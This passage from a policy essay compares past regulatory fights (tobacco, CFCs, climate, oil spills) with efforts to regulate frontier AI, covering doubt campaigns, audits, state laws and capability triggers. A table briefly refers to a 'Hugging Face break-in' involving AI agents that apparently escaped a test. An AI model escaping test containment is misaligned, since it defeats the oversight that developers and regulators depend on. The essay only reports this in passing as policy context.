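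Their main example is the testing of AI models for dangerous abilities. Several developers have promised to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached some threshold, and they describe these tests as rigorous. But when governments have considered binding rules, the same companies have stressed that the testing is immature. OpenAI called it "nascent" in 2023 and asked the government to help develop it. In his 2024 letter on SB 1047, Amodei called that immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". On this reading, the companies always treat the science as too immature for a law, even though they rely on it for their voluntary promises. Government institutes can add to the effect, since the public may assume that officials are making AI safe, while Britain's institute often keeps its test results private.

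The two positions are more compatible than they look, because an inexpensive test can be worth running even if it raises too many false alarms to justify fining anyone. Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests fail to protect people or that companies invented them to avoid the law. Anthropic's later conduct also counts against their reading, at least for that company, because it endorsed SB 53 in 2025 and asked for mandatory tests in 2026. A defender of their view could answer that SB 53 mostly required what Anthropic already did. Support for mandatory tests with real consequences would be better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, if it continues once Congress has written the details.

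### The charge that companies and donors fund exaggerated alarm

Many opponents of regulation think the deception comes from those who warn about AI risk. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Some of the industry's critics on the left agree with him about the fear-mongering but disagree with him about regulation.

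Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, compare alarm about AI risk to a moral panic, in which the press and the authorities portray some group as a threat out of proportion to the harm it does. Outsiders usually spread such panics, but they argue that the chief executives and investors behind AI are spreading this one themselves, because saying that a product could destroy civilisation also implies that it is enormously powerful and valuable. They think the alarm also distracts from present harms. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes a similar complaint, that political energy in Washington, London and Brussels has focused on speculative future systems.

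People who make this charge can point to large sums of money. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, had received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin. Politico reported in 2023 that a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had helped pay for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices. Anthropic is the largest known backer of Public First, and HR NEWS reported in late October 2026 that the company was about to attempt the largest stock market debut in history.

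They can also point to a warning that looks overdone in hindsight. In February 2019 OpenAI said its language model GPT-2 was too risky to release in full. It released the full model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and GPT-2 now looks very weak.

The four tests also apply to this charge. The equivalent of the tobacco files would be a message in which an executive who warns of catastrophe in public tells colleagues that the danger is small. Luccioni and LaCroix base their case on companies' motive, that they benefit from alarm, rather than on a document of this kind. Some of the funding is hard to trace, but the largest sums are known. As for repetition, OpenAI changed its position on GPT-2 once it had evidence, as an honest company would.

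Whether the warnings overstate the evidence depends on the warning. An advertisement that presented human extinction as settled science would go beyond the evidence by the standard of the international reports, and so would one that called the risk imaginary. But many of those who first raised the alarm had no AI product to sell. Bengio and Stuart Russell, both professors, signed the 2023 letter, and the pause it called for would have cost the leading companies a great deal.

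The marketing theory does not easily explain that letter, or why Anthropic is paying for campaigns to put binding rules on itself. The "bootleggers and Baptists" theory can explain the campaigns, if the rules would hurt Anthropic's rivals more. It is fair to suspect a commercial motive, but that suspicion would fit almost any behaviour, because an executive's warnings about AI can be read as advertising and his silence as hiding something.

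The complaint about distraction is easier to check, and legislation offers little support for it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act addresses a present harm, and Noema itself acknowledges that the EU's AI Act tries to regulate such harms too.

### Documents that would settle the matter

Neither charge yet has the kind of evidence that settled the argument about tobacco. Several records could supply it.

| Record | What would show a doubt campaign | What would show funded alarm |
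|---|---|---|
| Developers' internal risk assessments, with earlier drafts | Staff found a serious danger, and the company denied it or cut it from the published version | Staff thought the danger was small, and the company called it grave |
| Donor lists and advertising briefs of Build American AI and Public First Action | A developer paid for claims that AI is safe which its own tests contradicted | A developer paid for warnings which its own tests contradicted |
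| Contracts with academics and think tanks | The sponsor could choose the conclusion or block publication | The same |
| Messages to lobbyists and public relations firms | Instructions to question the science so as to gain time | Instructions to frighten voters so as to burden rivals or attract investors |

Some of this could become public without a leak. SB 53 already requires the largest developers to send California regular summaries of the risks from their own use of their models, and the state could compare those with what the same companies tell Congress. A disclosure rule covering every group that runs advertisements about AI legislation would reveal the donors on both sides. Lawsuits, and the Senate and Federal Trade Commission inquiries that began in 2026, may also uncover internal messages.

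The lack of an incriminating memo so far is only weak evidence that nobody is running a doubt campaign about AI risk. If a campaign had been running for three years, with a 10% chance each year of coming to light, there would still be a 73% chance (0.9³) that nobody had found it. Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance of such a campaign should lower that estimate only to about 15%.

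## Attempts to counter doubt

Governments, courts and researchers have tried to stop doubt from delaying laws by forcing companies to open their files, keeping companies away from policymaking, telling the public what scientists agree on, and setting up permanent bodies to assess the evidence. Some of these attempts have measurable results, but hardly anyone has measured whether they made laws pass sooner.

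### Opening the tobacco companies' files

A company cannot easily deny a danger once its own files show that it privately acknowledged it. Lawsuits in American courts can expose such files through discovery, the stage when each side must hand over relevant documents.

For forty years, plaintiffs obtained little from the tobacco industry through legal discovery. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999) describes a 1960 trial that R.J. Reynolds won, in the judge's view, because the jury saw no proof that smoking had caused the plaintiff's cancer. The company already had Claude Teague's survey of the evidence on smoking and cancer in its files. In 1958, three British scientists had toured the American industry and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. The companies also made lawsuits ruinously expensive, and one of Reynolds's lawyers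 boasted that it had won by making its opponent spend all his money.

In 1994 an anonymous whistleblower leaked a few thousand pages from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and a set reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. According to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Litigation documents*, the company sued to have the papers removed from the university's library and lost. Also in 1994, Mississippi, Minnesota, Florida and Texas each sued the industry to recover what they had spent on treating smokers. States could afford long lawsuits, and the companies could not argue, as they could against individual smokers, that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke.

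In its lawsuit against the tobacco companies, Minnesota mainly sought documents. Roberta Walburn, one of the state's lawyers, recalls in *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (1999) that the companies' lawyers claimed not to understand phrases such as "smoking and health". The state needed sixteen months and eight trial court orders to get the companies' indexes to their files. Its senior lawyers then read the files page by page, including thousands of pages about tobacco beetles, and copied one or two per cent of them. In one note, a Philip Morris research official told colleagues to send documents to Cologne, where the company had a laboratory, and said he would destroy any important letters they sent to his home.

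The companies fought hardest over tens of thousands of documents that they called confidential legal advice. The courts found that many contained science rather than legal advice, and that others lost their protection because they related to a crime or fraud. The US Supreme Court refused to step in, and a month later, on May 8, 1998, the companies settled.

| Date | What brought the documents out | Approximate number of pages |
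|---|---|---|
| 1950s to 1970s | Smokers' first lawsuits | Almost none |
| 1980s | Later lawsuits by smokers | 1.7 million |
| 1994 | Brown & Williamson leak | 4,000 |
| 1994–1998 | Minnesota's lawsuit | 35 million |
| By 2009 | All the settlements together | 70 million |

Minnesota's settlement with the tobacco companies required them to pay the state an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years and to keep two document depositories, in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England, open to the public for ten years. In November 1998, 46 other states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, which required the companies to put the documents online. It also bans agreements to suppress research (Idaho Attorney General, 2018). Judge Kessler's 2006 ruling extended the companies' duty to disclose until 2021.

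Minnesota sued thirty years after the Surgeon General's report on smoking and obtained the tobacco companies' files less than four years later. The leak made documents public much faster, and the university had put its papers online by the summer of 1995.

It is less clear that the documents hastened a federal law. When the Supreme Court allowed the release of the disputed files, Senator Frank Lautenberg predicted in the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco's Files Opened for Trial Use* that they would be "like 39,000 new lobbyists against the tobacco industry". A Senate committee had just approved a strong tobacco bill by 19 votes to 1. The companies then spent about $40 million on advertisements against the bill, and in June 1998 it failed because only 57 senators voted to end debate, three short of the 60 required. Congress did not give the FDA power over cigarettes until 2009.

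The files had clearer effects elsewhere. Hurt, Ebbert and colleagues report in *Open doorway to truth* (2009) that researchers from about 70 countries have published studies based on them. Hurt rates the result highly, as one would expect from someone who had testified for Minnesota. An expert witness for smokers, quoted in SEATCA's *One final look inside the archive that exposed Big Tobacco*, says that smokers now win about 75% of the trials in which he and others use such evidence to show a conspiracy. Smokers had almost never won before 1994.

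Forced disclosure is also incomplete. Japan Tobacco was not part of the Master Settlement Agreement, according to *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china*, so its files stayed private. The companies that signed still withhold some documents as privileged or confidential.

For AI, the method would work best after a harm whose cost a state could calculate, such as a cyberattack on its hospitals, so it would come too late to prevent a catastrophe. It would also be slow, though reading 35 million pages would take much less time now than in the 1990s. A model that was new when the lawsuit began would be obsolete by the time the documents came out, but they would still show whether its makers had told the truth about it. Lawsuits over other matters can also make documents public. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI has released some of the company's early emails, though most of them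 concern who would control the company.

### Keeping companies at a distance

A government can also try to keep companies from shaping policy. Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty in force since 2005, requires governments to protect their tobacco policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Under its guidelines, officials should meet the companies only when regulation strictly requires it, do so openly, and refuse donations and partnerships.

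Governments' own reports suggest that fewer than half comply with even the basic part of this. The WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global progress in implementation of the WHO FCTC* (2025) covers 129 of the 183 parties required to report. Of those 129, 44% said they had measures to limit unnecessary contact with the industry, and a quarter reported significant progress on Article 5.3. If none of the parties that failed to report had measures to limit contact, the share for the whole treaty would be about 31%.

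Campaigners separately score governments on their actions. Expose Tobacco's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025) covers 100 countries and finds that industry interference got worse in 46 and eased in 34. Only nine countries have put Article 5.3 into their tobacco laws, and only 14 have a register of lobbyists. Members of parliament in 14 countries promoted the industry's interests, some by filing bills on its behalf.

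The Dominican Republic, Switzerland and the United States have the three worst scores, and none of them has joined the treaty. That may mean the treaty helps, but a government close to the tobacco industry is also less likely to join. Neither source shows whether countries that follow Article 5.3 pass laws sooner.

WHO (2026), a synthesis of interviews with advocates, describes the article as "widely recognized but unevenly operationalized", meaning that officials know about the rule but find it harder to apply outside the health ministry. Tobacco companies court finance, trade and agriculture ministries, which have less reason to keep them away.

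Conflict-of-interest rules are milder, and usually let an expert take part if she declares her ties, or exclude her only from certain decisions. Declaring a conflict may help less than expected. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people estimate the value of a jar of coins and earned more when the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive gave more inflated advice than those who did not, perhaps because they felt free to exaggerate once they had warned their listeners. The listeners discounted the advice, but by too little. The experiment was very different from a Senate hearing, but it gives reason not to assume that disclosure solves the problem.

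A research fund that takes companies' money but gives them no say over its grants is a stronger safeguard. The best example is the Health Effects Institute in Boston, which has studied air pollution since 1980. The EPA and the motor industry each pay about half of its core budget, and an independent board runs it. In the 1990s industry groups attacked two large American studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. The institute had outside scientists reanalyse the data, and in 2000 they confirmed the main findings. Because the motor industry had helped pay for the reanalysis, it had little basis for calling it biased. The Council for Tobacco Research also claimed to be independent, but tobacco companies' lawyers helped choose its projects.

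AI developers have set up something similar. In 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, together with some philanthropists, put over $10 million into a fund for AI safety research, which an outside institute managed at first. The fund is tiny compared with what these companies spend on their own research, and they can stop paying whenever they like, which a compulsory levy would prevent.

Article 5.3 would be much harder to copy. Its guidelines assume that the tobacco industry's interests are irreconcilable with public health, and a health ministry can regulate cigarettes without the manufacturers' help because independent laboratories can test any packet sold in a shop. AI developers hold much of the evidence, including how a model behaves before release, what happened during training, and how customers misuse it. They also employ many of the people who understand it. A regulator that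 refused to meet them would know less about the danger, and would also shut out a company such as Anthropic when it asks for stricter rules.

The American constitution is a further obstacle, because it protects the right to petition the government. The California Attorney General's *Master Settlement Agreement* limits lobbying, but the tobacco companies accepted those limits to end the lawsuits. The parts of Article 5.3 that could carry over to AI are narrower. Officials could publish their meetings with AI companies, refuse gifts, and let developers supply data without letting them draft the rules.

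### Telling people what scientists agree on

Doubt campaigns often try to persuade the public that scientists disagree. Between 97% and 99.9% of peer-reviewed climate papers accept that humans are warming the planet, but many people think the agreement is much weaker. The obvious remedy is to tell them the true figure.

The largest international test, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), randomly assigned 10,527 people to three groups. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second group also read that 88% agree it is a crisis, and a control group read neither message. Before the experiment, participants estimated on average that about 85% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening.

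The study measures effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). The last column below converts *d* into the percentage of the control group that scored lower than the average person who read the 97% message, assuming scores follow a bell curve. If the message had no effect, this figure would be 50%.

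| Outcome | Effect of the 97% message (*d*) | Share of control group below the average reader |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientists' agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that people cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The message corrected what people thought scientists believed, changed their own beliefs a little, and had no detectable effect on whether they wanted action. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on wanting action was −0.03 to 0.08, which is consistent with a small benefit but not a large one. The message about a crisis had almost no additional effect.

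Earlier studies had similar results. A review that pooled previous experiments put the effect on perceived agreement at 0.56, and two reviews put the effects on beliefs and worry at around 0.1. One of those two found that such messages had no effect on support for action. Some American studies report an effect on policy support, but it is often indirect: people first change their view of the scientists, then of the climate and finally of the policy. The 27-country study was not designed to trace that sequence.

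The study did find that the message worked at least as well on people who leaned right or distrusted climate scientists, mainly because they had more to correct. But the participants were volunteers recruited on social media, and 68% had a degree, so many may already have supported action. A single short message is also a weak treatment compared with years of advertising. However, few campaigns could get every voter to read even one message as carefully as people do in an experiment.

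AI risk is a poor subject for a consensus message because nobody can truthfully say that nearly all experts agree. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something as bad. A campaign could make that sound alarming, but it shows that the experts are split. The 27-country study suggests that even 88% agreement may be too low to persuade people, since earlier experiments found that a little visible dissent weakens the message. Opponents could also rebut an inflated figure by correcting it.

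Narrower statements would be harder to dispute. Experts largely agree, for example, that criminals use AI for scams and that no known method can guarantee that a model is safe. But a better message would still address public doubt, which is the wrong obstacle because two-thirds of Americans already want more AI regulation.

### Warning people about misleading tactics in advance

Psychologists have also tried to prepare people before they meet a misleading claim, an approach they call inoculation. They warn people that somebody may try to mislead them, show them a weak version of the argument, and explain what is wrong with it.

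In 2017, Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested whether warnings could protect people from misinformation about climate science. They showed 2,167 Americans different combinations of messages, some including a real petition that claimed 31,000 scientists rejected human-caused global warming. Telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming raised their estimate of scientific agreement by about 20 percentage points. The gain vanished when people also saw the petition. A general warning that some groups mislead the public preserved about a third of the gain. A detailed warning, which explained that some signatures were fake and few signatories were climate scientists, preserved about two-thirds.

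Warning people about a misleading technique may help them resist claims that the warning didn't mention. John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker (2017) showed people an old cigarette advertisement that quoted doctors, and explained how companies use fake experts, without mentioning the climate. Those people then resisted a misleading article about climate change.

The best large-scale evidence again comes from tobacco. The Master Settlement Agreement paid for a national foundation, which in 2000 launched advertisements telling teenagers how cigarette companies had manipulated people. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the campaign accounted for about 22% of the fall in teenage smoking between 1999 and 2002. That result is impressive, but it concerns smoking, and none of these studies measured whether legislators voted differently.

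Warnings can also make people distrust honest claims. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of online games that teach players to spot fake news. They found that the games mostly made players more inclined to call any story false, without making them better at telling true stories from false ones. This would be a serious fault in a warning about AI, because honest researchers also ask for more evidence. An advertisement that taught voters to treat such requests as a trick would mislead them about a real scientific dispute. A warning about a specific practice, such as a group hiding who pays for it, would be fairer and would apply to both sides.

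### Permanent bodies that assess the evidence

A standing assessment body reports on the evidence at regular intervals, so that legislators do not have to judge between rival experts themselves. The IPCC is the usual model. Bengio's panel is partly based on it, but the two differ in ways that affect their speed and authority.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Two UN bodies founded it in 1988, and 195 governments are members | Leaders at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for it, and Britain provides the staff |
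| Writers | Hundreds of unpaid scientists, nominated mainly by governments | Over 100 experts under an independent chair |
| Government approval | Governments approve the main summaries line by line | None, though countries nominate advisers |
| Frequency | A full assessment every five to eight years, with special reports in between | Roughly yearly, with shorter updates |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |

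A government that has approved a report line by line cannot easily dismiss it as the work of activists. But this approval takes time, and governments sometimes use it to remove content. In 2014 they removed figures on emissions growth in countries of different income levels from an IPCC summary. Some feared the figures would weaken their position in climate talks.

Bengio's panel decides what its reports say and can publish them quickly, which suits AI much better than the IPCC's process. A full assessment of AI written in 2020 on the IPCC's timetable would have missed ChatGPT and everything since. But governments can also disown a text they never approved. *Time* reported in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the second full report, after supporting the first. The panel also has no treaty behind it, so it lasts only as long as some government is willing to run it.

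The United Nations created another panel in August 2025. Its 40 members are to report every year. It has a firmer mandate than Bengio's panel because the General Assembly set it up, but the United States voted against appointing its members in February 2026. Two panels could also produce slightly different reports, and a legislator who wants to wait could cite the differences as a reason to do so.

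An official assessment doesn't end a doubt campaign and may become its target. After the IPCC concluded in 1995 that people were probably influencing the climate, Frederick Seitz wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that Ben Santer, a lead author of the assessment, had improperly altered a chapter. Santer had made the changes in response to reviewers, as the rules required. Bengio's panel has fewer procedures that opponents could accuse it of breaking, but also fewer that it could cite in its defence.

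### Whether assessments have hastened laws

The IPCC's record is mixed. Its reports may have influenced the wording of climate treaties more than their dates. Governments signed the climate convention two years after the first report and the Kyoto Protocol two years after the second, but they had scheduled those negotiations anyway.

Assessments have a better record where a law already specifies the next step. The Montreal Protocol requires its members to review their controls at least every four years using expert assessments, and lets them tighten limits on chemicals already covered without a new treaty. In 1987 they agreed to halve the use of CFCs. After assessments of the science, they voted in 1990 to end CFC use in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Cheaper substitutes also made those votes easier.

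Britain's move to a stricter climate target is easier to trace. In October 2018 the IPCC published a special report on what it would take to limit warming to 1.5°C. Within days, ministers asked the Climate Change Committee, a statutory adviser, whether Britain's target should change. The committee recommended net zero emissions by 2050 in May 2019, and Parliament made that target legally binding in June, less than nine months after the IPCC report. Large protests and a departing prime minister who wanted a legacy helped. But the 2008 Climate Change Act had already created the committee and given ministers the power to amend the target, so Parliament did not need to pass a new act.

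Most AI legislation has no such connection. The International AI Safety Reports trigger no legal process, and legislators have no deadline for responding to them. The EU's AI Act comes closest to the British arrangement. It sets up a scientific panel of independent experts who can formally alert the Commission's AI Office to a dangerous model. The Commission can then investigate the model or impose the Act's stricter duties on it without asking Parliament for a new law.

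## Attempts to pass laws over opposition

Correcting doubts about AI risk doesn't remove the points at which opponents can block a bill, and opponents of AI laws mostly rely on other arguments anyway. Supporters of regulation have therefore also tried to get around their opponents by starting in states and cities, winning over part of the industry, keeping bills ready for a crisis, agreeing in advance what would trigger a rule, and recruiting people inside the companies.

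### Starting in states and cities

A city council has few veto points, and an industry can't send lobbyists to every council. If a law works in one city, other cities can copy its text and will have some evidence of how it affected local businesses.

The campaign against second-hand smoke spread in this way. In 1986 the US Surgeon General reported that breathing other people's smoke can cause lung cancer. Congress banned smoking on flights but never in workplaces generally. San Luis Obispo, a small city in California, banned it in restaurants and bars in 1990. By the end of 2010, 24 years after the report, about half the states had banned it in workplaces, restaurants and bars.

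The tobacco companies responded by seeking state laws that would preempt local ones. Victor Crawford, a former tobacco lobbyist, said in 1995 that the industry could never win locally, so its first priority was to have state legislatures take away cities' power to regulate smoking. By 2004 more than fifteen states had such laws. In California, Philip Morris and other companies paid for a 1994 ballot measure, Proposition 188, which looked like a smoking restriction but would have replaced strict local bans with a weaker statewide rule. About 70% of voters rejected it.

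States have moved faster on AI. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*), about 17 months after the first full international report on AI safety. The law copies most of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and adds the yearly outside audit that California had dropped. The Illinois House passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it (WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026)).

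The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, gives the auditor access to the developer's unredacted documents and requires the developer to publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days. Although neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee may not depend on the result, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that without national standards, private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". California has since begun to write some standards for auditors, but it does not require anyone to hire one.

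| Law | Signed | What it does | Is an audit compulsory? | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports and audits for large frontier developers | Yes, every year | Whistleblower rules in January 2027; plans and audits in January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | September 2026 | Lets the state recognise expert auditors as "independent verification organizations" | No | Criteria due by May 2027 |
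| California AB 1405 | September 2026 | Makes AI auditors register and meet standards of independence | No | Auditors must register by January 2029 |

The California dates come from Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. It also describes a September 18 executive order in which Governor Newsom moved up some deadlines and asked experts to advise on placing verifiers inside AI companies and on a "kill switch" that the government could check. BSA, a software trade association, had warned that SB 813 could pull California away from international standards.

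State frontier AI laws may protect people in other states, unlike smoking bans in bars, which protect only the people inside. A safety plan written for Illinois covers the same model that people use in Texas. Developers are also unlikely to avoid these laws by withdrawing from the three states that have them. Illinois lawmakers estimate that those states make up about 40% of the American AI market, though only about 20% of the population, and few developers could afford to leave all three.

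The drawback is that one federal law could override all three state laws. Illinois tried to guard against this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a developer may comply with the state law by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but only if that standard also requires audits at least as strict as Illinois's. Illinois thereby shows Congress what it wants, but it can't stop Congress from preempting the law. Illinois also bars its cities from regulating frontier models. This was probably an easy concession, since few cities were likely to try, but it gives up the kind of local power that anti-smoking campaigners relied on.

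### Dividing the industry

A law rarely hurts every company equally. If supporters can win over the companies it would hurt least, legislators no longer hear a single view from the industry, and the remaining opponents have less money and expertise.

The standard example is DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed they were a health hazard. In 1980 it helped found an industry alliance against further rules, and it soon cut back its search for substitutes. By 1986 both DuPont and the alliance supported international limits. As late as March 4, 1988, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Eleven days later, a scientific panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere. On March 24, DuPont announced that it would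 phase out CFCs.

Scholars disagree about how much of this substitutes explain. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont expected to profit from a ban. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it was better placed than its rivals to sell replacements. But the replacements cost more, so few customers would have bought them without a law. Edward Parson argued in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that industry developed most of the alternatives after governments had agreed on limits. DuPont also faced possible American rules that would not bind its European competitors, which made a treaty more attractive. Substitutes help explain why DuPont was able to give in, but the new science and the threat of regulation better explain the timing.

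OpenAI has made a similar shift. It opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and in August 2025 it was still urging California not to duplicate requirements that the company was about to accept in Europe (OpenAI 2025). It then backed the Illinois bill, and in August 2026 it asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Fortune 2026). On September 9 it called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, and said that the risk of AI speeding up its own development required "more than voluntary commitments" (Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026)). The measures it wants include independent assessment, incident reporting and tests that a model must pass before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

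The state laws may be part of the reason. Suppose a national law would cost a developer $20 million a year, and the developer sees a 30% chance that more states will pass conflicting laws that cost it $100 million a year. The state laws then have an expected cost of $30 million a year, so the national law would save the developer money, but only if it overrides them. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Lehane (2026), presents state laws as steps towards a national standard and calls the process "reverse federalism".

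Developers' support seems to have helped in Illinois. In 2025 California dropped outside audits from SB 53, when Anthropic was the only major AI company to endorse the bill. In 2026 Illinois kept outside audits in its own bill over TechNet's objections, with both OpenAI and Anthropic in favour. The Hugging Face break-in can't explain the difference, because the company disclosed it ten days after Governor Pritzker signed the bill. But the two states differ in other ways, and by 2026 developers were already preparing to comply with two similar laws.

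The law they supported also suits them fairly well. The auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety plan but doesn't judge the quality of the plan. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, told WTOP News that a company could do everything in its plan and still release something risky. He called the law "a huge step forward" but wants outsiders to judge the models as well.

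SB 813 was a more direct attempt to attract companies. The bill came from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The first version offered developers legal protection. If a private body approved by the state had certified a model, courts would presume that its developer had taken reasonable care unless a victim proved otherwise (California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025)). Legislators removed that presumption in successive drafts (CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026)). In the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

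Removing the presumption protected victims but weakened developers' incentive to volunteer for an audit. Suppose a developer faces a 5% chance each year of a $400 million lawsuit, which it would lose half the time. Its expected loss is $10 million a year. If certification halved its chance of losing, it would save $5 million a year, more than enough to cover a $2 million audit. If an audit cut that chance only from 50% to 48%, it would save $400,000 a year, and the developer would be better off without one.

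DuPont could give up CFCs because they were a small part of its business, but frontier models are most of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell. For commercial reasons alone, both companies should find it much easier to support an audit than a rule that could keep a model off the market. Legislators who depend on the companies' support may therefore have to settle for process regulation such as audits.

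### Having a bill ready before a crisis

Supporters try to have a good bill ready before a crisis, because the policy window it opens may close before they can write one.

Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for some fifteen years when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. One of the main disputes was whether a federal limit on liability should override stricter state laws. The spill made it possible to pass one of the options already under debate, and Congress agreed to let states keep their own rules. The Oil Pollution Act passed both chambers without a dissenting vote and became law in August 1990, 17 months after the accident.

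In July 2026, there were many AI bills, but few addressed incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which had just happened. In mid-September, ten House members from both parties wrote to House leaders to ask for action on pending legislation. The table compares the FRONTIER Act and the four bills named in ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* with the break-in.

| Bill | Main purpose | Would it address agents that escape a test? |
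|---|---|---|
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Public reporting on training data and how models work | Barely |
| CREATE AI Act | Computing and data for researchers | No |
| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act | Risk guidelines for federal agencies | Only for AI that agencies use |
| Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act | Study of energy use and pollution | No |
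| FRONTIER Act | Safety plans, incident reports and outside verification for frontier developers | Partly |

Only the FRONTIER Act, then still a draft, came close. It would have the government license competing verification organisations and revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill but wanted officials to be able to make companies fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Lori Trahan's November outline would give officials more of this power, so the delay may have produced a stronger bill.

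The sponsors had legislative text, but they had not settled the dispute over preemption that was most likely to block it. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that the Speaker cancelled the last day of votes before the elections, so the letter's signatories had one day less to get the House to act before the recess.

The biggest drawback of this strategy is that it depends on somebody being harmed first. Sam Liccardo, the Silicon Valley Democrat, complained to Saxena that Congress was repeating what it had done with social media, when it waited for documented harm. A bill that has waited for years may also address a problem that is no longer the most current one.

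### Agreeing triggers in advance

An "if-then" commitment specifies what a company or government will do if AI reaches a certain capability. Transformer gives an example from Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk. If a model could stand in for an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons, its developer would have to prevent even determined people from getting such advice from it and guard its weights against terrorists. If the danger never appears, the commitment requires little beyond testing.

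The hard part is deciding whether a model has met the condition. Suppose a law forbids a developer to publish a model's weights if the model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task by at least ten percentage points. Researchers give the task to 100 novices who have the model and the internet, and to 100 who have only the internet. In the first group 32 succeed, compared with 20 in the second. The increase is 12 points, so the model seems to have passed the threshold.

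But with so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 0 to 24 points. The developer can therefore publish if the government has to prove that the increase is at least ten points, but not if the developer has to prove that it is less than ten. When the law passed, few people may have noticed the line that sets this burden of proof. If the true increase were 12 points, the trial would need over 3,600 people in each group to put the whole interval above ten.

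Opponents could also argue that the novices were unusually able, that the task was too easy, or that a real weapon would require other skills. Supporters could reply that the researchers had not got the model to perform as well as it could. Some of these objections would be fair, but each could take months to settle. A law can limit the delay by naming who decides, setting a deadline and stating what happens if the evidence is unclear.

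Under the Delaney Clause of 1958, a strict trigger in American food law, regulators could not approve a food additive that caused cancer in animals at any dose. In 1977, after studies found bladder tumours in rats fed huge amounts of saccharin, the FDA proposed a ban. Diet-food makers and many diabetics objected that the rat studies proved little about people. Congress suspended the ban for 18 months, required a warning label instead, and repeatedly renewed the suspension. Scientists later found that the tumours came from a process that does not occur in humans, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. The trigger worked as written, but the opponents were right about the evidence, and Congress could overrule the trigger whenever enough voters disliked the result.

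*Transformer*'s article, written during the debate over SB 1047, favours making developers adopt such commitments without dictating what they contain. Illinois has done much the same. Large developers there must define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, explain how they will respond, and pay a fine if they break their plan. But a developer can change a threshold it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

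Computing thresholds are easier to check, but they go out of date. Only a handful of models now exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations used in all three state laws. Mondaq cites forecasts of about 30 such models in 2027 and over 200 by 2030. By then the threshold may cover many ordinary products.

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This makes the law easier for doubters to accept, but its supporters then have to win at every veto point to keep it, whereas a permanent law stays in force unless its opponents can get a repeal through all of them. A renewal could fail simply because Congress ran out of time, though that is less likely if many people depend on the law, as the saccharin renewals showed.

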